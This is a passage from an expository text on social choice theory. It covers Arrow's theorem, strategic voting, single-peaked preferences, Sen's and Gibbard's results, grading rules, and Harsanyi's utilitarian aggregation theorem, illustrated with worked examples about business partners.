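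They also prove the stronger result that for every rule of this kind, there is a profile in which the cycle runs through all the options, so the group has no overall ranking. A cycle among only three options can be fairly harmless if the group prefers a fourth option to all of them.

Rules that never produce cycles violate other conditions. The Borda count always gives a transitive ranking because it ranks options by their total points, but it violates independence. The alphabetical rule violates the Pareto condition. If the partners want a rule that always satisfies the first four conditions, they have to let one member's strict preferences settle every pair.

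### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem is about rankings of options, not the reasons behind them. Ana may rank launching first because she expects strong demand, or because a failed launch would not trouble her much. A decision analyst would treat these cases differently, since new evidence about demand might change Ana's mind only in the first case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Arrow's result also applies to beliefs if people only rank hypotheses from more to less likely. But expected utility requires numerical probabilities, and the theorem does not cover rules for combining them.

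The impossibility remains even if the partners supply cardinal utilities instead of rankings, as long as no one can compare one partner's utilities with another's. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in 1970.

The theorem also does not show how often a rule fails. A rule violates Arrow's conditions whether it breaks down in one of the 2,197 profiles or in half of them. Arrow stated that the majority cycle "need not occur".

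A group with one decision to make may wonder why other profiles matter. The economist Ian Little raised this objection in 1952. If people's tastes changed, he wrote, we would expect a new group ranking, but we would have no reason to demand that it resemble the old one in any particular way. Independence requires such a resemblance. In 1976 Robert Parks, and separately Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, answered with impossibility theorems for a single profile. They replaced independence with neutrality, which requires the group to rank two pairs of options the same way if the members' preferences about both pairs follow the same pattern.

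Neutrality is easier to reject than independence, however. Suppose that Paul wants to receive some of Peter's money and Peter wants to keep it. They have these preferences whether Peter is rich and Paul poor or the other way round, so neutrality requires the group to judge both transfers alike. The economist Paul Samuelson ridiculed neutrality for this kind of reason. A group that rejects neutrality can rank its options by their effects on equality, for instance, but its members then have to agree on how much equality matters.

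The theorem gives no reason to drop one condition instead of another, so it is not an argument for dictatorship either. A supporter of one-person rule can fairly point out that a dictatorship avoids cycles while satisfying independence and the Pareto condition. Arrow accepted that a dictatorship can be as rational as an individual. But in 1950 he preferred to give up unrestricted domain, hoping that members of a society share enough values that the troublesome profiles do not arise.

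### Honest reporting

The proof takes the members' rankings as given. In practice someone has to ask for them, and members may have reasons not to answer truthfully.

Suppose the five voters now use the Borda count to elect one option. Three of them rank A over B over C, and the other two rank B over A over C. If everyone reports honestly, A wins by 8 points to 7. But if the two pretend to like C more than A and report B over C over A, their favourite, B, wins by 7 to 6.

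When critics raised this objection, Borda is said to have replied indignantly that he had intended his scheme for honest people. Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, who had proposed similar methods in the Middle Ages, recommended that voters first swear to tell the truth and rid themselves of all sins.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that the problem extends far beyond the Borda count. Their theorem concerns rules that choose a winner and need not rank the other options. Suppose a rule accepts every possible profile, always picks exactly one winner, and lets each of at least three options win in some profile. Suppose also that no member is a dictator, which here means someone who always gets an option she likes at least as much as any other that could win. Then in some profile, a member can get a winner she prefers by reporting a false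 ranking instead of her true one.

In the example two voters lied together, but the theorem is about one voter acting alone. Under the Borda count, a single voter can also gain by lying. Suppose ties go to the alphabetically first option, and one of the two voters sincerely ranks B over C over A while the other ranks B over A over C. With honest reports, A and B get 7 points each, and A wins the tie. If the voter who ranks A second moves it to last place, A drops to 6 points and B wins.

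Some theorists see this as the best argument for independence. The dishonest voters succeeded by moving C, which could not have worked if the rule had compared A and B separately. The political scientist Iain McLean writes that without the condition "you have gross manipulability".

A voter who could gain by lying still has to work out how, which usually requires knowing a good deal about how the others will vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick showed in 1989 that under some voting rules, working out how to vote strategically can be an NP-hard problem, which roughly means that no known method solves all large cases quickly. This difficulty gives no protection in a small vote, such as one among three partners on three options.

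A partner can also gain by misreporting when the partners report utilities. When they added up their utilities for the launch decision, waiting won by 2.6 to 2.2, although Ana wanted to launch. She had honestly reported a utility of 0.75 for waiting. If she had reported 0.3, waiting would have scored 2.15 and launching would have won.

A dictatorship gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences. The dictator gets what she asks for, and the other members' reports change nothing. This is an advantage of having one decision maker, because an analyst working for Ana alone can expect her to answer his questions as truthfully as she can. But if Ana decides to take Ben's and Chloe's preferences into account, she loses this advantage, because she has to ask them and they have the same reason to exaggerate as in a vote.

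## Ways around Arrow's theorem and what each gives up

Arrow's theorem rules out only methods that meet all of his conditions and use only the members' rankings. A group that gives up one condition, or gathers more information than rankings, has many methods to choose from. What it loses depends on which condition it gives up.

### Limiting the preferences a rule must handle

Suppose Dev and Ella join Ana, Ben and Chloe as partners, and the five must set an advertising budget. Their favourite amounts are $10,000 for Ana, $20,000 for Ben, $30,000 for Chloe, $80,000 for Dev and $90,000 for Ella. Each partner prefers whichever of two amounts is closer to their favourite, as long as both are on the same side of it. Such preferences are called single-peaked because a graph of how much a partner likes each amount rises to one peak and then falls.

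Chloe, Dev and Ella vote for $30,000 over any smaller amount, and Ana, Ben and Chloe vote for it over any larger amount. Chloe is the median voter, with as many partners wanting less as wanting more, and her favourite beats every other amount. The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that this always happens when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, and that majority voting then never produces a cycle. According to the Public Choice Society (2024), Black was surprised to find that only Condorcet and Charles Dodgson, the Oxford logician better known as Lewis Carroll, had worked out some of the basic logic before him.

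With preferences like these, majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain. Chloe gets her way here, but she isn't a dictator, because Ben's $20,000 would win if Dev changed his mind and wanted only $15,000. Nobody gains by lying. If Ella claims to want $500,000, Chloe is still the median voter, and if Ella claims to want less than $30,000, she only pulls the result further from her true favourite. If the partners instead took the average of their favourites, which is $46,000, Ella would have good reason to exaggerate.

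The partners' rankings of the three office buildings do not fit this pattern. With three options on a line, the middle one can't be anybody's last choice, but Ana ranks C last, Ben ranks A last and Chloe ranks B last, so no building can go in the middle. Amartya Sen found a weaker condition that also prevents majority cycles. Among any three options, there must be one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. The office rankings don't meet this condition either, because each building appears once in every position.

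When the number of voters is even, majority voting can produce ties that make the group's preferences intransitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one voter ranks three options C, A, B and another ranks them B, C, A. Both rankings are single-peaked along the line B, C, A. A ties with B and B ties with C, yet both voters prefer C to A. The economist Hervé Moulin's remedy is to add a "phantom" voter, a fixed, made-up ranking that is single-peaked along the same line and counts as one more vote.

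Single-peaked preferences are plausible when everyone cares about one feature, such as cost. With two features, majority voting can produce cycles again. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe must set budgets for both advertising and training. Ana wants to spend nothing on either. Ben wants $60,000 for advertising and nothing for training, while Chloe wants $60,000 for training and nothing for advertising. If we plot each package on a graph, with advertising on one axis and training on the other, each partner prefers whichever package is closer to his or her ideal. The table shows these distances in thousands of dollars for three packages:

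| Package | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: no advertising, $20,000 for training | 20 | 63 | 40 |
| Q: $40,000 for advertising, no training | 40 | 20 | 72 |
| R: $20,000 for advertising, $40,000 for training | 45 | 57 | 28 |

Ana and Chloe prefer P to Q, Ana and Ben prefer Q to R, and Ben and Chloe prefer R to P. The partners could avoid this cycle by voting on each budget separately. The median favourite amount is zero for each budget, so they would spend nothing, even though Ben and Chloe would both rather spend $30,000 on each.

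When a group votes on packages like these, each package would usually lose a majority vote to some other package. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that someone who controls the agenda can then lead the group from any package to any other by a series of majority votes. Black's result therefore helps only groups whose members' preferences meet its condition, and no voting rule can ensure that they do.

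### Accepting a vaguer group ranking

Arrow requires the group's ranking to be transitive for ties as well, so if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A must tie with C. Sen showed in 1969 that a rule can meet all the other conditions if only the group's strict preferences have to be transitive.

One such rule ranks an option above another only if every member does, and otherwise declares a tie. When one owner ranks the buildings A, B, C and the other ranks them C, A, B, the rule puts A above B and ties C with both. This result fails Arrow's test but meets the weaker requirement.

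This rule gives every member a veto. In the office vote, the three partners disagree about every pair of buildings, so all three buildings tie and the partners still don't know which to lease. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that every rule allowed by the weaker requirement works similarly, giving two powers to a set of members he called oligarchs. If all the oligarchs prefer one option to another, the group does too, so a lone oligarch is a dictator. If even one oligarch prefers one option to another, the group can't rank the preferred option below the other.

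A larger oligarchy spreads power more widely but makes the group less decisive. Suppose each oligarch is equally likely to prefer either of two options, independently of the others. A single oligarch always reaches a decision. Two oligarchs agree half the time, three agree a quarter of the time, and five agree only one time in 16.

An even weaker requirement is that the group's strict preferences never form a cycle. The five partners could then rank one option above another whenever at least four of them do. With three options, a cycle would have three steps, each needing at least four votes, for a total of at least 12. But nobody with a transitive ranking can support more than two of the three steps, so the five partners can supply at most 10 votes and no cycle can form. No single partner has a veto, because the other four have enough votes to decide.

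With five options, the rule can produce a cycle. A cycle through all five needs 20 votes, four for each step, and the five partners can supply exactly 20 because each can support four of the steps. Only requiring unanimity would exclude such cycles, and that would give every partner a veto. Even with three options, the rule treats every 3–2 split as a tie. This indecision is hard to avoid. The economists Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1972 that if a group has at least four members and one person's change of mind is always enough to break a tie, a rule without cycles that meets Arrow's other conditions must give someone a veto.

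### Overruling a unanimous preference

Rules that violate the Pareto condition are mostly useless, like the one that ranks the buildings alphabetically. But Sen gave a serious reason for sometimes violating it. In his example, Lewd and Prude disagree about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for Lewd to read it.

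Suppose each man may decide for himself whether to read the book. The group must then rank Lewd reading it above nobody reading it, because that is Lewd's decision. It must also rank nobody reading it above Prude reading it, because that is Prude's decision. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto condition requires the group to rank Prude reading it above Lewd reading it, which completes a cycle.

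One response lets personal rights override the unanimous preference. Another restricts the profiles instead, by excluding preferences about other people's private lives. Neither would help with the office vote, because the choice of a shared building is not any one partner's private business.

### Letting other options count

A group that gives up independence can use the Borda count, but the result may then depend on which options are on the list. In the earlier five-person vote, B beat A by 7 points to 6. Without C, A would have won by 3 points to 2. The two voters who favour B can therefore nominate C, which all five voters like less than B, and win without lying about their preferences.

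In plurality voting, where the option with the most first choices wins, a similar nomination can backfire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an electorate in which 34% rank the options x, y, z; 33% rank them y, z, x; and 33% rank them z, y, x. Option x wins, although 66% rank it last. If z's supporters had not nominated it, y would have beaten x by 66% to 34%.

How much the Borda count's violations of independence matter in practice is unclear. McComb and colleagues report that when Dym, Wood and Scott used it to rank designs, the violations rarely affected the top designs. Someone who can add options after learning how the others will vote could distort the ranking more.

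Independence also excludes some information that a fair decision may need. The economist Marc Fleurbaey imagines that Ann has ten apples and two oranges, while Bob has three apples and eleven oranges, and asks whether Bob should give Ann one apple and one orange. Both want more fruit, so we can't judge whether the transfer is fair from their preferences about it. It would help to know whether either of them would rather have the other's basket. But under independence the group can't use that preference, because nobody has proposed swapping baskets.

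Fleurbaey recommends a weaker condition. When comparing two options, the group may also consider which other options each person finds exactly as good as either one. This allows some judgements of fairness but still excludes much of the information that a Borda count uses.

### Using more than rankings

Sen thought the lesson of Arrow's theorem was that rankings contain too little information for good social choices. One way to add information is to let people grade the options. Suppose the partners grade the three buildings like this:

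| Building | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Median grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| B | Acceptable | Excellent | Poor | Acceptable |
| C | Poor | Good | Good | Good |

These grades match the rankings that produced the majority cycle, but C now wins because it has the highest median grade. Median grades can't form a cycle, and how two buildings compare depends only on their own grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that with an odd number of people, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. Arrow recognised late in life that his theorem had left out this possibility.

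The method assumes that the partners mean roughly the same thing by "good". If Ana is a harsh grader, her "poor" may express the same opinion as Chloe's "acceptable". The philosopher Michael Morreau showed that if people's standards can differ too widely, grades contain no more information than rankings, and an impossibility theorem much like Arrow's applies.

Sen concentrated on numerical measures of how well off each person would be. As we have seen, such numbers don't avoid the impossibility unless we can compare them between people. But we don't need every kind of comparison. Suppose the partners' welfare would be as follows:

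| Option | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 9 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Wait | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 |

A utilitarian would launch, because that gives the higher total. Someone who wanted to make the worst-off partner as well off as possible, as in the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, would wait, because Chloe would then have 5 instead of 2. Both rules meet Arrow's conditions once we restate those conditions for welfare numbers.

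The utilitarian rule requires a unit of welfare to mean the same for everyone, as it did when the partners added up their utilities, but where each person's scale starts doesn't matter. If we added 10 to both of Chloe's numbers, both totals would rise by 10 and their ranking would stay the same.

The starting point does matter for the worst-off rule. With the extra 10 points, Chloe would no longer be the worst off under either option. The lowest score would be 8 (Ben's) for launching and 6 for waiting, so the rule would now favour launching. Applying it requires knowing who is better off than whom, but doesn't require a common unit.

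These comparisons are hard to justify. On the 0-to-1 scales that the partners used earlier, a person content with cheap food and a person content only with caviar are equally well off when each gets what they want. People's resources are easier to compare, but the same resources may do more for one person than for another.

Sen thought that comparing different people's welfare might be justified, and even necessary, when a planner judges which policies are best for a society. Such comparisons are harder to use in voting, where people's rankings may be all that officials can collect. A group with a common scale for welfare still has to choose a rule for using it, such as maximizing the total or improving the position of the worst off. The economist John Harsanyi's theorem offers a reason for adding up utilities.

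### Whether a group needs to be rational

Buchanan objected to Arrow's basic approach, not just to one of his conditions. *Quotation of the Day*, by the blogger DBx (2017), quotes Buchanan's 1954 claim that voting and markets rest on a "philosophy of individualism which presumes no social utility." *Individual Rationality in Social Choice* (Econlib), a chapter he later wrote with the economist Gordon Tullock, makes the point more fully. In their view, only individuals choose, and a group decision is just the result of a rule that combines their choices. They saw no reason to expect or want those results to be orderly.

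According to Econlib (2013), Buchanan thought the shifting majorities in a cycle could protect minorities, because the losers of one vote could join the majority in a later one. If the partners leased a building for one year at a time and moving cost nothing, they could follow the cycle and each have their favourite building every third year.

Arrow had replied to Buchanan that a transitive ranking makes the order of the votes irrelevant, and in 1973 the economist Charles Plott made this idea precise. Suppose a group divides its options into smaller sets, chooses from each set, and then chooses among the winners. Its choice is path independent if every way of dividing the options leads to the same final result. Plott found that path independence requires only that the group's strict preferences be transitive, which is a weaker condition than the one Arrow had imposed.

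However, by Gibbard's theorem, a group that meets this weaker requirement and keeps Arrow's other conditions still has an oligarchy. If the partners won't give anyone a veto, they have to accept that the order of votes will sometimes matter. That may be tolerable for a series of small decisions, where the losers get another chance. It is more serious for a ten-year lease, because whoever sets the agenda can decide where everyone works for a decade.

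### Riker and the will of the people

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), William Riker used Arrow's theorem to attack what he called populism, the view that laws in a democracy should express the will of the people. He denied that such a will exists. Patty and Penn's *The Debates Surrounding Social Choice* (2015) describes his position as being that perhaps the only benefit of democracy is that voters can remove bad politicians from office. This pessimistic view of voting is not an argument for a single ruler, since a ruler whom nobody can remove lacks the one benefit Riker allowed.

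The most common reply is that cycles rarely occur. Much of Mackie's *Democracy Defended* re-examines the supposed real-world examples. According to Patty and Penn, Mackie tries to show that nearly every published case is mistaken. Dowding's *Can Populism Be Defended?* (2006) finds Mackie strong on these empirical claims but less convincing on why Riker might be wrong in theory.

Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, argues that the reply fails even if cycles never happen. Riker's target was a principle about what makes laws legitimate. Such a principle should specify what legitimacy would require whatever people wanted, so it can't depend on their having preferences that don't produce cycles. On this view, the rarity of cycles helps a committee that has to vote next week, but it doesn't defend the claim that laws are legitimate because they express what the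 people want.

Patty and Penn think both Riker and his critics are wrong. They agree with Riker that the theorems matter in the real world, but they think we need democratic government because competing aims are hard to reconcile. If everyone's aims were compatible, a group would need political institutions much less.

### When options and preferences change

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch objects that Arrow's theorem treats options and rankings as fixed, and so leaves out the most important part of making decisions, in which people create new options, criticise existing ones and change their minds. If they find a better policy, they may all come to support it, though no formula for weighing their original preferences could have produced it. Deutsch also distrusts compromises, because they can produce a policy that nobody thought would work.

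In the office vote, for example, the cycle would no longer matter if one of the partners found a fourth building that all three liked best, or if they learned that Ben opposed building A only because of its parking, which the landlord could fix.

The philosopher Thomas Pyne suggests in *Arrow's Theorem and Democratic Political Practice* that people don't fully know their own preferences and discover them partly through political dealings with others. A shopper may intend to buy the things on a list in her pocket without being able to recall them. Similarly, someone's preferences may become clear only when she has to respond to people who want something else.

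Discussion might also make preferences more similar in structure. If it leads people to see a question mainly as one of cost, their preferences may become single-peaked even if they still disagree about how much to spend. Researchers have tested this with deliberative polls, which record participants' preferences before and after discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the results are consistent with this idea but more evidence is needed.

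Deutsch's objection shows that a group facing a cycle should look for better options before it considers how to count votes. But the group may run out of time, or its members may still disagree after a good discussion. The theorem then applies to the options and preferences they have. New options can also create cycles. Ana, Ben and Chloe had no cycle when they voted on advertising and training separately, but one appeared when they considered packages that combined the two.

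### One person with several criteria

Criteria can take the place of voters in Arrow's theorem. The mathematician Kenneth May used this analogy in 1954 to explain why individuals sometimes have cyclic preferences. The engineer who compared four designs by weight, power-to-weight ratio and cost had a cycle much like the partners'. If the theorem applies to her, a single decision maker has less of an advantage over a group.

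Suppose one design is 2 kilograms lighter than another but costs $50 more. From the rankings alone, the engineer knows only that one design is better on weight and the other on cost. But if she is willing to pay $30 for each kilogram saved, the lower weight is worth $60 to her, and she should choose the lighter design. She can compare any two designs this way, and because she converts everything to dollars, her preferences can't form a cycle. This common scale is why Scott and Antonsson deny that Arrow's theorem applies to engineering design.

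Franssen objects that such methods solve a different problem. They start from the engineer's overall preferences between designs and work out how much importance she gives to each attribute. They cannot be used to work out which overall preferences she should have if she has only a separate ranking for each criterion. Measuring each criterion on its own numerical scale would not be enough either, because the scales would lack a common unit, just as different people's utilities can.

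He is right about an engineer who has only rankings, but most engineers know more than that. An engineer can see that one design is 2 kilograms lighter than another, and she can decide how much she would pay to save a kilogram by considering one simple trade. If that price stays roughly the same from one design to the next, she can use it to compare a hundred designs she has never ranked.

The philosopher Susan Hurley, writing about moral values, gave another reason to doubt that the theorem applies to criteria. Voters can change their preferences, but if one design is lighter than another, the criterion of weight can rank them in only one way. There may therefore be no need for a rule that handles every possible profile. This argument works for one set of designs, but an engineer who wants a method for all her future projects can't rely on it, because the next set may produce a different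 pattern of rankings.

The dispute therefore depends on what information the decision maker is allowed to use. McComb and colleagues cite a recommendation by Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer that researchers in this debate state their assumptions about this. They also argue that whether Arrow's theorem applies can change during a project. It applies early on, when team members may disagree about which criteria matter and how to measure them, but stops applying once they agree on the criteria.

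Majority voting can avoid cycles even when the partners disagree somewhat about trade-offs. Suppose Ana would pay $10 to save a kilogram, Ben would pay $30 and Chloe would pay $80, and they care only about weight and cost. If Ben prefers the lighter of two designs, so does Chloe, and if he prefers the cheaper one, so does Ana. The majority therefore always agrees with Ben, so its preferences can't form a cycle. If the partners also care about noise, they can disagree about how much to pay for less noise as well as for less weight, and cycles become possible again.

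## Groups that agree on the facts: adding up utilities

The partners added up their utilities for the launch decision, but they could have combined them another way, such as by multiplying. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave a reason for adding utilities when a group's members agree on the probabilities and differ only in what they want.

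### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has three assumptions. Each member's preferences among gambles meet the axioms of expected utility. The group's preferences among the same gambles meet them too. And whenever every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility for any option is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, give or take a constant that affects no choice:

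U = w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂ + … + wₙ·uₙ

Here u₁ is the first member's utility for the option, w₁ is that member's weight, and so on.

Suppose Ana and Ben have money for one of three projects. Funding nothing is worth 0 to both of them. If Ana's weight is w and Ben's is 1 − w, the projects score as follows:

| Project | Ana | Ben | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | w |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

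The third project wins if w is between 0.4 and 0.6. Ana's favourite wins above 0.6, and Ben's wins below 0.4. Whatever w is, the group has a complete ranking without cycles, so a broker could not lead it round in a circle, as one did with the office leases. But the theorem does not determine w.

To see why the group has to add, consider two gambles that nobody will ever offer Ana and Ben. In one, they toss a fair coin and fund the third project if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The other gives a 30% chance of the first project, a 30% chance of the second and a 40% chance of nothing. The coin toss is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to Ana, and the other gamble is worth 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 to her. The same goes for Ben. Both are indifferent, so the group must be too. If we count funding nothing as 0 for the group, this means:

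0.5·U(third) = 0.3·U(first) + 0.3·U(second)

U(third) = 0.6·U(first) + 0.6·U(second)

The group's utility for the third project is therefore a weighted sum of Ana's 0.6 and Ben's 0.6. The weights are the group's utilities for the first two projects. If we choose the group's scale so that these weights add up to 1, we get the last column of the table. The same steps work for any project that is worth between 0 and 1 to each of them.

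Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove the theorem in a similar way and trace the adding of utilities to the laws of probability. Their proof requires outcomes in which one person gets something good and the other doesn't. They note that Harsanyi's own proof relied on an unstated assumption of this kind. Later proofs don't need the assumption, but without it more than one set of weights may fit the same group.

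Harsanyi's third assumption concerns only indifference, so it permits zero and even negative weights. A group could count Ben's gains as losses and still satisfy the assumption. If the group must also prefer any option that is better for someone and worse for no one, the weights can all be chosen to be positive.

### The restriction that Harsanyi drops

Harsanyi requires more of a group than Arrow does, because it must have coherent preferences among gambles as well as a transitive ranking. But he drops Arrow's restriction on comparing different people's utilities. As in the launch decision, changing the unit of one member's scale can change which option has the highest weighted sum, whereas a rule that made no comparisons would have to give the same ranking whatever units the members used.

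Sen had shown that Arrow's impossibility still applies to a rule of that kind. Mongin (1994) proves in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that this remains true when the members' utilities come from their choices among gambles.

There are two ways to remove the impossibility. The group can explicitly compare units by deciding how much a gain of 1 on Ana's scale counts against a gain of 1 on Ben's. Or it can require its own preferences to satisfy the independence axiom of expected utility, which is different from Arrow's independence condition. Mongin shows that these two requirements are equivalent, given Arrow's condition and a Pareto condition. Under those conditions, a group that satisfies the axiom therefore compares its members' utilities, even without intending to.

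Harsanyi's original theorem covers only one profile. Sen objected that the weights might then depend on the utilities themselves. Mongin answered this objection with a version that covers every profile of expected-utility functions. It keeps Arrow's independence condition, restated for utilities, and gives one set of weights for all profiles.

### Where the weights might come from

Ana and Ben could ask which of them has more at stake. If the first project would save Ana's career and the second would merely please Ben, most people would give Ana more weight, but it is hard to say how much more. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, notes that many modern economists reject such comparisons. He defends them using a unit from the economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this treats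 every noticeable step as equally valuable, whoever takes it. A more sensitive person would therefore gain more from the same rise in income, and it isn't obvious that Ben should count for more because he notices finer differences.

Arrow later became less hostile to comparisons of utility between people. According to the economist Peter Hammond, Arrow acknowledged in 1977 that work based on them might be useful.

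Harsanyi used an analogy with probability to answer people who think such comparisons have no factual basis. Someone who meets Savage's axioms acts as if she had a probability for every event, even when she has little evidence. Similarly, he argued, anyone who meets his conditions must act as if she compared people's utilities. This explains what a group's weights mean once it has them, but it gives Ana and Ben little help in choosing theirs.

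They could avoid the question by using equal weights on scales from 0 to 1, as the partners did for the launch. This is easy to apply and looks impartial, but such scales hide how much each person has at stake, as they did for the two people choosing holidays. Equal weights on these scales also make the ranking depend on irrelevant options. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, give an example with costs instead of utilities. They divide each person's costs by the gap between that person's highest and lowest cost, and add up the results:

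| Costs of the third option | Total for x, which costs (2, 4) | Total for y, which costs (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 8) | 1.33 | 1.67 |

At first x and y tie. When the third option changes, x becomes better than y, although the costs of x and y stay the same. Anyone who can add an extreme option to the list can therefore change the weights.

A group can also set the weights by negotiation. Baucells and Sarin (2002), in *Group Decisions with Multiple Criteria*, show that two people need to agree on only one number. In their example, both people's utilities run from 0 for $0 to 1 for $1,000, and $500 has a utility of 0.5 for the first person and 0.75 for the second. If they agree that its utility for the pair is 0.55, the first person's weight must be 0.8, because 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55.

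That one compromise determines all the others. The two people's utilities for $200 are 0.2 and 0.4, so the pair's must be 0.24. Suppose they agree on 0.32 instead, which seems reasonable in itself, and then compare a 60% chance of $500 with a gamble that gives a 75% chance of $200 and a 12% chance of $1,000. The first person prefers the chance of $500 by 0.30 to 0.27, and the second prefers it by 0.45 to 0.42. Yet under the utilities they agreed on, the pair must prefer the other gamble by 0.36 to 0.33, which violates the Pareto condition. People who compromise separately on each question can therefore make choices that none of them wants.

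In a larger group, not every pair has to negotiate. If Ana and Ben agree on their relative weights, and Ben and Chloe agree on theirs, the relative weights for Ana and Chloe follow, much as two exchange rates determine a third. This requires a stronger Pareto condition, which says that if a group is split into two subgroups and both prefer an option, the whole group must prefer it too.

An advantage of negotiated weights is that the members have accepted them. But the weights may reflect who is more stubborn, or who would lose less by walking away, rather than who has more at stake. Baucells and Sarin also assume that every pair can reach an agreement, but real pairs sometimes can't.

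Finally, the group could ask an outside judge, who might reason as Harsanyi suggested. She imagines having an equal chance of being each member, with that member's tastes and circumstances, and asks which option she would prefer. If she meets the axioms of expected utility, she gives everyone equal weight on a common scale. To construct the scale, however, she must compare being Ana with the first project funded to being Ben with the second funded, which is the comparison Ana and Ben found difficult. Rawls also disputed the equal weighting, and thought someone in her position should put the worst-off first.

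A judge who sets the weights has a good deal of power, since moving w from 0.5 to 0.7 changes the group's choice from the third project to Ana's favourite. But she isn't a dictator in Arrow's sense, because she is not a member of the group and, once she has fixed the weights, the ranking changes with Ana's and Ben's preferences, not hers.

### Tossing a coin for an indivisible good

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond questioned whether a group should meet the axioms of expected utility. Suppose Ana and Ben have equal claims to a good that they can't divide, and it is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. With equal weights of 0.5, giving the good to either of them scores 0.5. Tossing a coin for it also scores 0.5, so the group must be indifferent between tossing a coin and giving the good to Ana. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both of them a chance.

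The objection is to applying the independence axiom to the group's preferences. The axiom implies that a lottery between two equally good options is no better than either. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) cites the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who had helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that those in the boat should have drawn lots, because that was the fairest way to treat people with equal rights.

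Harsanyi replied in 1975 that lotteries have no such value. He added that even if they did, chance has already distributed talents and fortunes among us, and he asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Another problem is that if a toss is always better than giving the good to someone directly, nobody ever gets it, because once Ana wins the toss, the group again has to choose between giving her the good and tossing a coin for it.

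Epstein and Segal answer that a group should consider the chances people have already had. Once Ben has lost the toss, his claim is no longer equal to Ana's, so there is no reason to toss again. They replace the independence axiom with weaker conditions and derive group utilities that are quadratic, such as the product of the two members' expected utilities. If the good raises a person's utility from 1 to 2, giving it to Ana scores 2 × 1 = 2, while tossing a coin scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. A group that uses this formula no longer maximises expected utility, and its later choices depend on chances its members have already had.

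Ana and Ben may be able to toss a coin without giving up the axiom. Perhaps Ben would mind losing a fair toss less than being passed over. If losing the toss is worth 0.1 to him instead of 0, and the same is true of Ana, the toss scores 0.5 × (1 + 0.1) = 0.55, compared with 0.5 for an outright gift. Counting this difference is like counting regret when Ms Jones chooses a treatment. A lottery can also prevent favouritism by whoever hands out the good, and Harsanyi could accept that as a reason for using one. Neither argument would satisfy someone who thinks the toss is fairer even if nobody minds how the decision is made and the official is honest.

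### Whether the sum measures well-being

Harsanyi believed he had justified utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Harsanyi (1979), in *Bayesian Decision Theory, Rule Utilitarianism, And Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, claimed that expected utility and the Pareto requirement together lead inescapably to a utilitarian morality. Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, objected that the theorem adds up numbers that represent preferences among gambles, without showing that these numbers measure how well off people are.

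Ana's utility of 0.6 for the third project means that she would accept it in place of a 60% chance of her favourite. She might accept it because she dislikes risk, even though it gives her only half the benefit of her favourite. Suppose the same is true of Ben. With equal weights, all three projects then produce the same total well-being, but the third has the highest sum of utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe how adding up people's utilities gives extra weight to gains for those who are badly off if people are cautious about risks to their own well-being. Adding up utilities matches utilitarianism only if people are neutral about such risks, so that a guaranteed amount of well-being is exactly as good for them as an even chance of twice that amount or nothing. The theorem therefore links a group's attitude to inequality with its members' attitudes to risk, but it does not prove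 utilitarianism.

Harsanyi thought that Sen was quibbling over words. He replied that if a group always maximises this sum, refusing to call the numbers welfare only disguises what the group is doing. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, concedes that Harsanyi missed Sen's point but defends him. She argues that before decision theory, the word "well-being" was probably too imprecise to settle whether one gain was twice as large as another, so Harsanyi could use gambles to give it a precise meaning. She accepts the separate criticism that the theorem supports only a weighted sum.

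The partners don't need to settle this dispute to have a coherent ranking. But it matters if they chose equal weights to maximise their total well-being, because the option with the largest sum of utilities may not do that.

### A best choice, given the weights

Step 3 of the argument against group decisions was that no acceptable rule merges the members' beliefs and preferences into one set. For Ana and Ben, who agree on the probabilities, a weighted sum of their utilities is an acceptable rule. If they also agree that w is 0.5, they should fund the third project in the same sense that the owner of the firm should launch her product.

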